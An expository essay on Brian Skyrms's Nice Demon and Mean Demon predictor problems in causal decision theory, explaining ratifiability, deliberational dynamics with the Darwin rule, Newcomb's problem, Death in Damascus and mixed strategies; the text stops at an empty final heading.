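# The Nice Demon and the Mean Demon: two predictor cases about stable choice in causal decision theory

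## How a prediction can make a choice confirm or undermine itself

The Nice Demon and the Mean Demon are two decision problems that the philosopher Brian Skyrms devised. They belong to the literature on causal decision theory, the view that a person should pick the act with the best expected results and give no weight to what the act merely indicates about the world. In each problem, an agent has two options, and a demon who is very good at foreseeing choices has already predicted which one she will take and set the payoffs accordingly. The nice demon rewards her for doing what he predicted, and the mean demon punishes her for it. Her choice cannot change what the demon has done, but it is good evidence of it. So as she leans towards one option, that option may start to look better to her in the nice demon's case and worse in the mean demon's.

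### Newcomb's problem and two kinds of expectation

The set-up is essentially Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and has left it empty if he predicted that she would take both.

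| | He predicted one box | He predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A person gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever the prediction was. But people who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

Two formulas correspond to these two ways of looking at the matter. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, writes K for a state, meaning a way the world may already be that the act cannot influence. In Newcomb's problem there are two states, one for each possible prediction. V(A & K) is the value of doing act A when state K holds, which is just an entry in the table. Summing over the states gives

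U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A & K)

V(A) = Σ P(K given A) × V(A & K)

A causal decision theorist maximises U. She gives each state the probability she assigns to it now, whichever act she is evaluating. An evidential decision theorist maximises V, and weights each state by its probability on the condition that she does the act. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who introduced the two letters in 1978, took V to measure how welcome the news of an act would be and U to measure how well the act serves the agent's goals. (The formula for U in this short form assumes that act and state together settle the payoff. Where they leave something to chance, causal decision theorists use a longer one.)

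*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) works through the example with a predictor who is right nine times in ten. V is then $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. U depends on p, the agent's present probability that the million is in the box. It is $1,000,000p for one box and $1,000,000p + $1,000 for both, so U is $1,000 higher for two-boxing whatever p is.

Philosophers still disagree about which formula is the right guide, but the dispute over the demon cases is mostly among those who already accept U. In Newcomb's problem, U ranks the options the same way at every value of p, so a causal decision theorist can decide without knowing p. With either demon, the ranking depends on p, which in turn depends on what the agent thinks she is about to do.

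Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, states the background assumptions. The predictor bases the prediction on a disposition in the agent that will later cause her choice. The agent knows the payoffs and is certain that the prediction is accurate. She cannot leave the choice to a coin or other chance device (a mixed strategy), perhaps because the world is deterministic or because randomising carries a heavy penalty.

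### Ratifiable options

Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* (1965) is the founding text of evidential decision theory, proposed a test for such situations in its second edition of 1983. A decision is ratifiable, in his informal account, if the act comes out best by the probabilities the agent thinks she would have once she had finally decided on it. Skyrms makes this exact. Let U(B given A) be the causal expected utility of B, worked out with the probabilities the agent would have on learning that she does A:

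U(B given A) = Σ P(K given A) × V(B & K)

Then A is ratifiable if and only if U(A given A) is at least as great as U(B given A) for every option B. To test this, the agent supposes that she will do A, revises her beliefs about the prediction accordingly, holds those beliefs fixed, and checks whether any other option would serve her better.

With the nine-in-ten predictor, Newcomb's problem gives these figures:

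| | U of one box | U of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Supposing she takes one box | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Supposing she takes both boxes | $100,000 | $101,000 |

One-boxing is unstable because an agent who supposes that she will take one box finds that she would do $1,000 better by taking two. Two-boxing is the only stable option, since an agent who supposes that she will take both boxes finds that she would do $1,000 worse by taking one. Making the predictor more accurate changes the expected payoffs but not these $1,000 differences.

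The table also shows how testing for ratifiability differs from maximising V. U(A given A) equals V(A), so the two values of V from Huttegger's example, $900,000 and $101,000, appear on the diagonal. An evidential decision theorist compares these two values and takes one box. Someone testing for ratifiability compares figures within a row, where the beliefs about the prediction stay the same and only the act varies.

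Jeffrey wanted to repair evidential decision theory without bringing causal notions into it. He had come to accept that an act with the highest V is sometimes the wrong one, and he hoped that requiring acts to be ratifiable would rule out such acts. Skyrms doubts that this requirement avoids causal notions, because applying it means deciding which propositions describe states that the acts cannot influence, and that is a causal judgement. Anyone who has made that judgement already has what she needs to calculate U, and could maximise U instead.

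The idea proved more useful in causal decision theory, where Harper and Paul Weirich restated it as a test of whether a choice is stable. In *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, Harper (1986) recommends choosing, from among the ratifiable options, one with the highest unconditional U. He argues that an agent who commits herself to an unratifiable act thereby gains evidence that the commitment is irrational. Weirich also wants agents to look for options that would have the highest expected utility if realised, but he thinks a further rule must supplement this requirement and sometimes override it.

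Skyrms proves a modest guarantee for agents who follow the test. Suppose an agent ends her deliberation certain that she will do A, A was ratifiable throughout some final stretch of it, and her probabilities for the states given each act changed continuously during the deliberation. Then no option has a higher U than A when she acts. Once P(A) is 1, U(B) equals U(B given A) for every B. If some B were better than A at the end, then by continuity B would also have been better, given A, a little earlier, so A would not have been ratifiable then.

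The guarantee is of limited help to an agent who has several ratifiable options, or none. Newcomb's problem has exactly one ratifiable option, but under the nice demon both options are ratifiable, and under the mean demon neither is.

### Deliberation as a process

Whether an option is ratifiable depends on what the agent would believe after settling on it. Skyrms modelled how she gets from indecision to that point, and Harper (1993) describes the model in *Dynamic Deliberation*. At any moment, the agent gives each option some probability of being the one she will take, and these probabilities make up her state of indecision. She calculates U for each option and averages the results, weighted by these probabilities. The average is the utility of the status quo, which is what she could expect if she had to act at once with those chances of taking each option. She then moves probability towards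 options that are better than the status quo.

This changes how likely she thinks she is to choose each option. Her choice is evidence about the prediction, so she also revises her beliefs about the state. In the simplest version, her probabilities for the states given each act stay fixed, and the new probability of K is the sum of P(A) × P(K given A) over her options. If she is certain that the predictor is accurate, her probability that he foresaw A equals her probability of doing A. She then recalculates U with the new beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

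Skyrms left open exactly how far she should move at each round. He asked only that her rule "seek the good", which imposes two conditions:

- The rule raises the probability of an option only if that option has a higher utility than the status quo.
- If any options have a higher utility than the status quo, the rule raises their combined probability.

Pacuit (2012) notes in *Models of Strategic Reasoning* that all rules of this kind have the same stopping points, which are the states of indecision in which no option is better than the status quo. When the agent's beliefs about the prediction have also stopped changing, the agent is in a deliberational equilibrium. The agent may then have decided, with all the probability on one option, or may remain divided with no reason to lean further either way.

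The rule that Harper uses for his examples is the Darwin rule, which Skyrms based on the evolutionary games of the biologist John Maynard Smith:

new P(A) = P(A) × U(A) / U(status quo)

In one of Harper's examples, a player is evenly divided between two acts with utilities of 0.5 and 0.75. The status quo has an expected utility of 0.625, so the probability of the better act rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.75 / 0.625 = 0.6.

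The same rule can be applied to Newcomb's problem. An agent who starts evenly divided, facing the nine-in-ten predictor, gives the million a probability of one half. U is $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both, and the status quo is worth $500,500. Her probability of taking both boxes therefore rises to about 0.5005. That makes the million slightly less likely, which lowers both utilities by the same amount and leaves two-boxing $1,000 ahead, so her probability of two-boxing keeps rising. After about a thousand rounds she is 99 per cent sure that she will take both boxes, and close to 90 per cent sure that the opaque box is empty.

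Because the Darwin rule multiplies, an option with probability zero stays at zero however good it is, so the rule seeks the good only among options that the agent has not already ruled out. The rule also needs a scale without negative utilities. If every utility is negative, an option worse than the status quo gives a ratio above 1, and the rule raises its probability. The payoffs in the Mean Demon case are losses, so anyone applying the rule there must first add a constant to every payoff.

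Armendt (2019) argues in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that an agent should deliberate in this way rather than just take whichever option has the highest U at the start, because a rational choice should rest on all the relevant beliefs she has when she makes it. These include her beliefs about her own leanings when a predictor has acted on those leanings. Skyrms attached the proviso that she should continue only as long as further thought is worth the effort.

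Isaac Levi raised a more basic objection, that people cannot assign a probability to an act while deliberating about it. If he is right, there are no states of indecision to model. Ratifiability also faces a problem if P(K given A) is defined in the ordinary way, as a ratio with P(A) in the denominator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Levi's view with James Joyce's, on which a deliberator may sensibly assign probabilities to any event, including her own acts. Betting odds are a poor measure of these probabilities because a bet on one's own act may affect whether one does it, but this does not show that deliberators lack such probabilities.

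Weirich leaves out the process. He assumes that thought takes no time, so an agent's starting point cannot excuse her final choice. He and Skyrms therefore use the same cases to address rather different questions.

### Where the two cases come from

Skyrms began his work on deliberation in "Causal Decision Theory", a 1982 article in the *Journal of Philosophy*. According to Harper, Skyrms was answering Jeffrey and Ellery Eells, who had argued that a reflective agent could maximise V and still make the choices that causal decision theory recommends. They reasoned that once she knows her own beliefs and desires, her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so V and U rank the options alike.

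Huttegger reconstructs Skyrms's reply for Newcomb's problem, supposing that the evidential link between act and prediction fades as the agent becomes certain of what she will do. While she is undecided, the link is still strong and V is higher for taking one box, so she drifts toward that choice. Near certainty, the link is so weak that V is higher for taking both boxes, so she drifts back. She settles in between and never reaches the choice that Jeffrey and Eells expected. Huttegger thinks a better model of deliberation restores much of the agreement they wanted.

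Both demons come from the 1982 article. Weirich cites page 706 as the source of the Nice Demon, and Armendt traces the Mean Demon to the article's discussion of deliberation. Armendt also notes that the Mean Demon has the same form as Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus (1978), in which a man tries to avoid Death by choosing between two cities, and Death has very probably foreseen his choice.

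The payoffs from here on come from matrices published after the original article. For the Nice Demon, I use the numbers that Weirich printed in 1986 and Skyrms printed again in 1990. For the Mean Demon, I use Skyrms's 1990 numbers. Skyrms introduced his 1990 Nice Demon matrix as "a version of" the Nice Demon, so we can't assume that the original article used the same numbers.

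## The Nice Demon: two options that each confirm themselves

The nice demon pays the agent for doing what he predicted, and he pays twice as much for one act as for the other. Weirich and Skyrms both give these payoffs:

| | He predicted Act 1 | He predicted Act 2 |
|---|---|---|
| She does Act 1 | 1 | 0 |
| She does Act 2 | 0 | 2 |

The agent is certain that the demon has correctly predicted her choice. If she supposes that she will do Act 1, she is sure that he predicted it, so Act 1 is worth 1 to her and Act 2 is worth 0. If she supposes that she will do Act 2, Act 2 is worth 2 and Act 1 is worth 0. So both acts are ratifiable. Skyrms suggests thinking of her as playing a pure coordination game with the demon, in which both players want their moves to match.

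Both acts can be ratifiable even if the demon is sometimes wrong. Suppose he predicts correctly with probability r whichever act she does. If she supposes she will do Act 1, then Act 1 is worth r and Act 2 is worth 2(1 − r), so Act 1 is ratifiable as long as r is at least 2/3. Act 2 is ratifiable as long as r is at least 1/3.

### Where deliberation ends depends on where it starts

Let p be the agent's present probability that the demon predicted Act 1. Then

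U(Act 1) = p

U(Act 2) = 2(1 − p)

The two are equal at p = 2/3. Above that Act 1 is better, and below it Act 2 is. Because she is certain that the demon is right, p is also her probability of doing Act 1, and the Darwin rule becomes

new p = p² / (p² + 2(1 − p)²)

Let p be the agent's probability that she will do Act 1. If she starts with p at 0.9, Act 1 is worth 0.9, Act 2 is worth 0.2 and the status quo is worth 0.83, so p rises to 0.81/0.83, or about 0.98. An agent who starts with p at 0.6 also thinks she will probably do Act 1, but for her Act 1 is worth 0.6 and Act 2 is worth 0.8, so p falls.

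| Round | p, starting from 0.9 | p, starting from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.976 | 0.529 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.388 |
| 3 | above 0.999 | 0.167 |
| 4 | above 0.999 | 0.020 |

The first agent settles on Act 1 and collects 1. The second settles on Act 2 and collects 2. They face the same demon and follow the same rule, and differ only in their initial probabilities for the two acts. Any other rule that seeks the good would move them in the same directions, though perhaps at a different speed.

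An agent who starts at exactly 2/3 stays there, since neither act is better than the status quo. This makes 2/3 a deliberational equilibrium, but it is unstable. The equilibrium odds on Act 1 are 2 to 1, and each round the Darwin rule squares the ratio of the agent's current odds to the equilibrium odds, so any small departure grows quickly. After eight rounds, an agent who started at 0.67 is about 99 per cent sure of Act 1, and one who started at 0.66 is more than 99 per cent sure of Act 2. The status quo is also worth less at the equilibrium, only 2/3, than at any other value of p.

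Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, use the term Decision Dependence for the general phenomenon that what a person ought to do, given her beliefs, can depend on what she believes she will do. Evidential decision theory's recommendation doesn't depend on that belief here. The agent is sure of getting 1 given Act 1 and 2 given Act 2, so those are the values of V for the two acts whatever p is, and an evidential decision theorist always picks Act 2.

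### Whether self-knowledge removes the conflict

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, uses an example to explain why Eells expected self-knowledge to make V and U agree. A gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking then looks like evidence of cancer, because smokers are more likely to have the gene. But suppose the gene can affect a person's choice only through her beliefs and desires. If she already knows how much she wants a cigarette, she learns nothing more about her genes by lighting one.

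Philosophers call a felt sign of this sort a "tickle", and a proposition describing the agent's own beliefs and desires a "metatickle". If T is the metatickle, Eells's claim is that

P(K given A and T) = P(K given T)

V and U are equal once the agent is certain of T. Eells assumed that whatever the predictor in Newcomb's problem detects in a rational agent must influence her choice through her beliefs and desires, which she can know as well as he does. Jeffrey's version does not rely on a common cause. He held that an agent acts on the probabilities she has at the end of deliberation, and that by then her act tells her nothing she does not already know.

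Skyrms used the Nice Demon in 1990 to show that this cannot work in general. He considers an agent who gives both acts some probability until the last moment, when one of them reaches 1. He then imposes two conditions on how her beliefs change:

- Her probabilities for the states given each act change continuously. Otherwise a model could produce agreement by a sudden jump at the end.
- Her deliberation is coherent, so nobody can take advantage of it with a "Dutch book", a set of bets that she thinks fair but that together lose her money whatever happens.

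When deliberation ends, the rejected act has probability zero, so its V is undefined because it depends on probabilities given that act. Skyrms therefore compares U at the end with the values V approaches as deliberation nears its end. He proves that no model of deliberation meeting these conditions makes U and V agree in the limit from every coherent starting point.

The proof needs only one starting point. In it, the agent assigns probability 0.9 to doing Act 1 with the demon having predicted Act 1, 0.1 to doing Act 2 with the demon having predicted Act 2, and zero to any mismatch between act and prediction.

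1. The probability of a mismatch has to stay at zero. At the start, the agent would give away a bet that pays $1 if there is a mismatch, since she thinks it worthless. If she later raised the probability to, say, 0.05, she would pay five cents to get the bet back. She would then have lost five cents for certain.
2. So until the last moment she is certain of a correct prediction given either act. V is 1 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2 throughout, and these are also the limits.
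3. If she ends up certain of Act 1, continuity makes her certain that the demon predicted it. U is then 1 for Act 1 and 0 for Act 2.
4. If she ends up certain of Act 2, U is 0 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2.
5. Neither pair of values matches the limits of V, which are 1 and 2.

How serious a problem this is for Eells and Jeffrey depends on which act she settles on. If she settles on Act 2, the theories disagree about how good Act 1 would have been, but both rank Act 2 first. If she settles on Act 1, they rank the acts in opposite orders and so recommend different acts. A causal deliberator who starts from this prior and follows the Darwin rule moves toward Act 1.

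In a note, Skyrms allows that the argument may not be decisive, because a defender could say that this special kind of rational agent should not have such a prior. But another result in the same article makes this reply harder to defend. Skyrms proves that if an agent knows she will end by maximising U, and knows how she would break a tie, she must already be certain that she will choose a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem she must therefore be certain from the start that she will take both boxes, so V is undefined for one-boxing and no conflict arises. Under the nice demon, both acts are ratifiable, so the result rules out nothing. She can be 90 per cent sure of Act 1 as long as she expects to learn something before she acts that will settle her choice. Skyrms concludes that for agents with this much self-knowledge, the hard cases are ones like the Nice Demon, not Newcomb's problem. A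 defender who wants to bar the prior needs some further principle, and it would be circular to require certainty of Act 2 on the ground that it has the higher payoff.

### The Popcorn Problem

The defence also fails in a more everyday case, which Sobel (1986) uses against Eells in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*. A man at the cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen, too briefly for anyone to notice, when and only when there is popcorn. He thinks he is very suggestible, and is nearly sure that he will go for popcorn if and only if the signal influences him.

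| | There is popcorn | There is no popcorn |
|---|---|---|
| He goes | very good | very bad |
| He stays | bad | so-so |

Since he is nearly sure that there is no popcorn, U is higher for staying. But V is higher for going, because if he went, that would be a nearly certain sign of popcorn. Sobel notes that these beliefs could instead be based on the manager's being a very reliable predictor, who stocks popcorn according to what he foresees in order to maximize sales and minimize waste. That manager is in effect a nice demon, and going and staying are both ratifiable by Skyrms's definition.

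For the sake of argument, Sobel grants Eells that repeated deliberation eventually makes acts and states independent. The man calculates V and finds that going is better. Because he knows that he maximises V, he becomes more confident that he will go, and therefore that there is popcorn. Each further calculation strengthens both beliefs. In the end he is nearly sure that there is popcorn whether or not he goes, and he goes. His acts are no longer evidence about the popcorn, as Eells wanted, but it is his own deliberation that has convinced him the popcorn is there. Sobel suspects that Eells missed this by concentrating on cases like Newcomb's problem, where the right act is better in every state.

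Jeffrey's own version of ratifiability does no better. It separates the final decision from the act, and compares the V of each act on the supposition of a decision. If the man has finally decided to stay, news that he was going after all would suggest that the signal had worked on him. That news would still be a sign of popcorn, so going has the higher V. If he has decided to go, he is nearly sure that there is popcorn whatever he then does, so going again has the higher V. Going is therefore the only ratifiable choice on this test, even though he started out nearly sure that there was nothing to buy.

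### How far Huttegger's reconciliation reaches

Huttegger tries to defend Eells's and Jeffrey's accounts by changing how the link between act and prediction weakens. In Skyrms's 1982 model, the link weakens only as the agent becomes more certain of her act, so she can stop deliberating while still undecided, when her acts are still evidence about the prediction. Huttegger sees no reason for her to stop there, because she may still have something to learn about her inclinations. In his model, her probabilities for a state given each act keep moving closer together throughout deliberation, whatever she is inclined to do.

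This is enough for Newcomb's problem. Once the acts are no longer evidence, taking both boxes has a higher V as well as a higher U, so an evidential deliberator ends up taking both, even if she leans towards one box at first.

Huttegger limits the result to agents who act "with integrity", meaning that only their probabilities, utilities and accepted decision rule determine their choices. An agent may instead believe that the predictor knows things about her that she cannot discover by reflection. Her acts may then remain evidence about the prediction until the end of her deliberation, and she may take one box.

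Huttegger works through only Newcomb's problem, which has a single ratifiable option. Khan extends the model to Death in Damascus, where neither option is ratifiable, and finds that the answer can depend on the agent's starting beliefs. Khan also gives a test for other problems with two acts and two states, which is whether acts and states are independent at any of the beliefs that give the two acts the same V. If they are, it matters exactly how the link fades; otherwise, as in Newcomb's problem, it doesn't.

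To apply the test to the Nice Demon, let x be the probability that the demon predicted Act 2 given that she does Act 1, and y the probability that he predicted Act 2 given that she does Act 2. V is 1 − x for Act 1 and 2y for Act 2, so the acts have equal V when x + 2y = 1. Independence means x = y. Both conditions hold when x = y = 1/3.

Suppose the demon is almost perfect, so that x starts near 0 and y near 1, and the agent starts out 90 per cent sure that she will do Act 1. If x and y meet halfway, as Khan finds more plausible, both end at about 1/2. V is then 0.5 for Act 1 and 1 for Act 2, so she does Act 2. If both instead move to 0.1, roughly her initial probability that the demon predicted Act 2, V is 0.9 for Act 1 and 0.2 for Act 2, so she does Act 1. Huttegger's conditions allow either version. A causal deliberator with the same starting beliefs does Act 1, so the two agents agree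 only in the second version. If the agent is certain that the demon predicts correctly, the link between act and prediction cannot weaken at all without raising a probability from zero, which is the incoherence in the first step of Skyrms's proof.

Huttegger's reconciliation therefore does not extend to cases with two ratifiable options, at least not without a further argument about how the link fades.

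### The complaint that causal deliberators settle for less

An evidential deliberator always gets 2, but a causal deliberator who starts at 0.9 gets 1, which seems to count against causal decision theory. Weirich, for one, holds that Act 2 is the rational choice.

In *Back to ratificationism?*, Schwarz points out a possible weakness in Skyrms's model. When equilibria differ in value, deliberation can end in one that is not the best. Schwarz adds that this can happen even to an agent who starts out indifferent between her options, and not only to one with a very lopsided starting point, which may seem an odd way to begin deliberating. With the nice demon's usual payoffs, an evenly divided agent moves to Act 2, the better equilibrium. But suppose that Act 1 paid 1.5 if the demon had predicted Act 2. Both acts would still be ratifiable, and settling on Act 2 would still pay twice as much as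 settling on Act 1. For an evenly divided agent, though, Act 1 would have an expected payoff of 1.25 and Act 2 only 1, so she would move to Act 1 and end up with 1 instead of 2.

Schwarz compares Skyrms's deliberators with ones who "look and leap", going directly to the best equilibrium. The leapers generally do better. But in Skyrms's model each change of belief results from evidence, and the leap doesn't seem to. An agent who goes from 90 per cent sure of Act 1 to certain of Act 2 has not found that Act 2 is better given her present beliefs. Schwarz says his intuitions about such cases are not very strong. In another post, *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, he asks whether every equilibrium is acceptable, only those an agent could reach by deliberating, or only the best ones. He prefers the last answer.

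A causal decision theorist can reply that the agent has good evidence that the payoff of 2 is not available. She is 90% confident that the demon has set the payoffs so that Act 2 yields nothing. When she settles on Act 1 and gets 1, she is right that Act 2 would have got her 0. Sobel similarly holds that if the man in the cinema is nearly sure there is no popcorn, the only sensible thing for him to do is stay in his seat, however good a sign getting up would be.

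I find this reply stronger for the cinema than for the demon. The man may have seen the vendor packing up, which is evidence about the popcorn that does not depend on what he will do. The agent's 0.9 is her probability that she will do Act 1. If it rests on a long record of choosing the first option she is offered, she has ordinary evidence too. But if she only feels drawn to Act 1, her only reason for thinking the 2 unavailable is an inclination she is still deciding whether to follow.

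Harper makes a similar point with a two-player game. The first player can take a sure 0.6 or let the second player move, with a chance of getting 1. From evenly divided starting probabilities, the Darwin rule leads the first player to take the sure 0.6, but Harper argues that rational players would reach the outcome that pays 1. He says that getting this result from Skyrms's model would require showing that rational agents would not start with evenly divided probabilities. That would mean working out the starting probabilities by reasoning about the game, whereas Skyrms takes them as given.

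## The Mean Demon: no option that confirms itself

The mean demon charges the agent for doing what he foresaw, and he charges twice as much for one act as for the other. Skyrms's 1990 payoffs are all losses or zero:

| | He predicted Act 1 | He predicted Act 2 |
|---|---|---|
| She does Act 1 | −50 | 0 |
| She does Act 2 | 0 | −100 |

If the agent supposes that she will do Act 1, she is sure that the demon predicted it, so Act 1 is worth −50 to her and Act 2 is worth 0. If she supposes that she will do Act 2, Act 2 is worth −100 and Act 1 is worth 0. Either way the other act looks better, so neither is ratifiable. Skyrms suggests thinking of her as playing a zero-sum game against the demon, who wins whatever she loses and so wants their moves to match.

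Both acts can be unratifiable even if the demon is fallible. Suppose he is right with probability r whichever act the agent does. If she supposes that she will do Act 1, she expects to lose 50r by doing it and 100(1 − r) by switching, so Act 1 is unratifiable if r is above 2/3. Act 2 is unratifiable if r is above 1/3.

An evidential decision theorist has no trouble choosing Act 1, because V is −50 for Act 1 and −100 for Act 2.

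### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper had already discussed a problem of this form in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo. Somerset Maugham told a version of the story in his play *Sheppey* (1933), and Armendt notes that other versions go back to the ninth century or earlier.

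Gibbard and Harper turn the story into a decision problem by supposing that Death works from an appointment book, made up weeks in advance from very reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if the book names the city he is in. As he leans towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that the book names Aleppo, so Damascus looks safer. When he leans back towards Damascus, the opposite happens.

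Death is equally bad in either city, so the man's two options are balanced when he thinks each city is equally likely to be in the book. The Mean Demon is asymmetric, and so are the versions of Death in Damascus that Reed Richter introduced in 1984, in which travel makes the outcome worse. In Khan's version, survival is worth 10 and the journey subtracts 1, so the options are balanced when the man thinks the probability that Aleppo is in the book is 0.45.

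### Where deliberation settles

Let x be the agent's present probability that the demon predicted Act 1. Then

U(Act 1) = −50x

U(Act 2) = −100(1 − x)

The two are equal when x = 2/3. Act 1 is better when x is lower, and Act 2 is better when x is higher. If she is certain that the demon is right, x is also her probability of doing Act 1.

To apply the Darwin rule, add 100 to every payoff so that none is negative. An agent who starts evenly divided now values Act 1 at 75, Act 2 at 50 and the status quo at 62.5, so x rises to 0.5 × 75 / 62.5 = 0.6. At that point Act 1 is worth 70, Act 2 is worth 60 and the status quo is worth 66, so x rises again, to about 0.64. The next round takes it to 0.65. An agent who starts at 0.9 comes down instead, to 0.85 and then 0.79. Close to 2/3, each round roughly halves the remaining distance. (A larger constant would slow the approach but would not change where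 it ends.)

Deliberators moved away from 2/3 under the nice demon, but here they move towards it from any starting point that gives both acts some chance. Armendt points out that an agent who adjusts her probabilities continuously will not swing back and forth as she approaches it. An agent who moves in separate steps may overshoot, but she will still settle there if her steps shrink suitably over time.

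At the equilibrium, each act has a U of about −33. But an infallible demon has foreseen whichever act the agent ends up doing, so she knows she will lose either 50 (Act 1) or 100 (Act 2). Act 1 has a U of about −33 because she thinks there is a 1/3 probability that the demon predicted Act 2, in which case she would lose nothing by doing Act 1. If she has a 2/3 chance of ending up doing Act 1, her average loss is 2/3 × 50 + 1/3 × 100, or about 67.

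In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz argues that this gap undermines the equilibrium. Skyrms values a state of indecision at the weighted average of the acts' utilities, which is −33 here. Schwarz prefers to treat indecision as a state of mind that has some chance of causing each act. If the demon can foresee which act it will cause, indecision is worth −67, and either act, at −33, is better than remaining undecided. The agent then has a reason to decide, but neither act is ratifiable.

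To sharpen the problem, Schwarz imagines that Death always foresees how indecision will end but foresees only 60 per cent of straight decisions. Simply choosing a city would give the man a 40 per cent chance of survival, but the other city would then look safer. Schwarz is not sure whether the man should make that choice anyway.

In a comment on the post, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow objected to treating indecision as a third option. If it were one, being evenly divided between the two cities would still be an equilibrium, and the theory would both require and forbid the same state of mind. Schwarz agreed that indecision is not an option, but held that a theory that accepts it as a solution must still take into account how badly an undecided agent does. Gallow's point removes the contradiction, but an agent who ends up undecided when facing an infallible mean demon still loses 67 on average.

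### What the agent can know about her own choice

The Mean Demon also limits how well an agent can know herself. Skyrms showed that an agent who knows that she will maximise U, and how she would break a tie, must be certain of choosing a ratifiable act. The Mean Demon case has no ratifiable act, so no probabilities are consistent with both pieces of knowledge. If she expects no further information and works out that she will do Act 1, she is certain that the demon predicted Act 1. Act 2 then has the higher U, so she will not do Act 1. The same reasoning rules out Act 2.

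Expecting to learn something before she acts does not help. If she would do Act 1 after certain findings, then Act 1 must have the highest U after each of them, and therefore also given only that she does Act 1. Act 1 would then be ratifiable, which it is not.

If she does not know how she would break a tie, she must give a prediction of Act 1 a probability of 2/3, and nothing she learns may change it. Both acts then maximise U, so knowing that she will maximise U does not tell her which act she will choose. An agent who maximises U without knowing that she does can have any probabilities.

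Deliberation leads to these same probabilities, so an agent at the equilibrium has a tie to break and must not know in advance how she will break it. If she knew that she always takes the first option on a list, she would be certain of doing Act 1. The demon would have predicted it, and there would be no tie.

Self-knowledge doesn't reliably reconcile evidential and causal decision theory here either. Khan argues that Huttegger's method, which works for Newcomb's problem, can fail for unstable problems. In Khan's Death in Damascus, the evidential deliberator's preference depends on two probabilities: that the book lists Aleppo given that she stays, and that it lists Aleppo given that she flees. Staying has the higher V if they add up to more than 0.9, and fleeing does if they add up to less. If the two probabilities approach each other at equal speed, which Khan finds plausible, their sum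 never changes, so she ends up certain that she will choose whichever act had the higher V at the start. A causal deliberator instead ends up divided between the cities.

They could still agree if the two probabilities moved at unequal speeds. But the probabilities would have to meet at exactly 0.45, and at that moment her chance of fleeing would have to match the causal deliberator's. Khan thinks that such an agreement looks forced. (Khan puts the required chance of fleeing at 0.474. With Khan's payoffs and a predictor who is right 99 times in 100, it comes out nearer 0.45, but the argument does not depend on the figure.)

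The Mean Demon gives a similar result. Suppose the demon is almost infallible, and the probabilities that he predicted Act 2, given each act, converge to 1/2. V is then −25 for Act 1 and −50 for Act 2, so the evidential deliberator does Act 1, whatever her first inclination. The causal deliberator remains undecided, with probability 2/3 for Act 1 and 1/3 for Act 2. The two would agree only if both conditional probabilities settled at 1/3 just when the evidential deliberator was 2/3 sure of doing Act 1.

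### Leaving the choice to chance

An agent who cannot settle on either act might do better to let a chance device choose. Suppose the device selects Act 1 with probability 2/3, and the demon cannot foresee the result. If he predicted Act 1, she has a 2/3 chance of losing 50. If he predicted Act 2, she has a 1/3 chance of losing 100. Her expected loss is about 33 either way, which is better than a certain loss of 50 or 100.

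An agent may need a mixed strategy to satisfy the ratifiability requirement, but Harper (1986) does not count this against the requirement. Players in zero-sum games may also need mixed strategies to reach an equilibrium, and he sees no defect in requiring that solutions to those games be equilibria.

The analogy needs an assumption about the demon, however. Suppose that when he foresees that she will use the device, he bets on the likelier result and sets the payoffs for Act 1. Then, supposing she uses it, she is sure that he predicted Act 1, and she would lose nothing by doing Act 2 outright. Using the device still limits her expected loss to 33, but it is not ratifiable. It is ratifiable only if, supposing she uses it, the probability that he predicted Act 1 is 2/3. Joyce (2009) warns for this reason that mixed acts are no panacea. In game theory, under the usual assumptions, some mixed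 act is always ratifiable, but merely giving an agent access to a chance device does not change the probabilities of the states.

A predictor can also punish randomising. Armendt cites a version from Weirich in which Death knows if the man has tossed a coin, and interrupts his other appointments to find him wherever he is. Skyrms lists several ways in which the mean demon might defeat the device:

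- Using it may carry a cost. At the equilibrium, the acts and the device all have an expected loss of 33, so any cost at all makes the device worse than either act.
- The demon may foresee that she will randomise.
- He may foresee the result. Her average loss is then 67, which is worse than doing Act 1 and losing 50.

Skyrms concludes that an agent cannot take for granted that a ratifiable option exists. Armendt agrees that mixing may be a good idea where it is available, and calls a ban on mixing a restrictive condition imposed from outside. But he warns against "solving" a decision problem by adding options, since this changes the problem.

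Charging a small fee for an honest device raises a different difficulty. Whatever x is, at least one of the two acts has a U of about −33 or better, so the device never has the highest U once the fee is included. A causal decision theorist will therefore refuse to pay even one unit for it. Yet someone who pays one unit has an expected loss of about 34, while someone who refuses is certain to lose 50 or 100. Arif Ahmed used a case of this kind against causal decision theory in "Dicing with Death" (2014), where a man can pay for a coin toss that Death cannot foresee.

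In *Dicing with death*, Schwarz considers a version in which a man who is undecided between the cities can be certain that he will face Death. Tossing the coin then looks better to him than staying undecided, but so does going straight to either city. He therefore has a good reason to stop being undecided, but that alone does not give him a reason to buy the toss instead of choosing a city, which is the choice Ahmed's objection depends on.

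### Regret, ties and the need to settle

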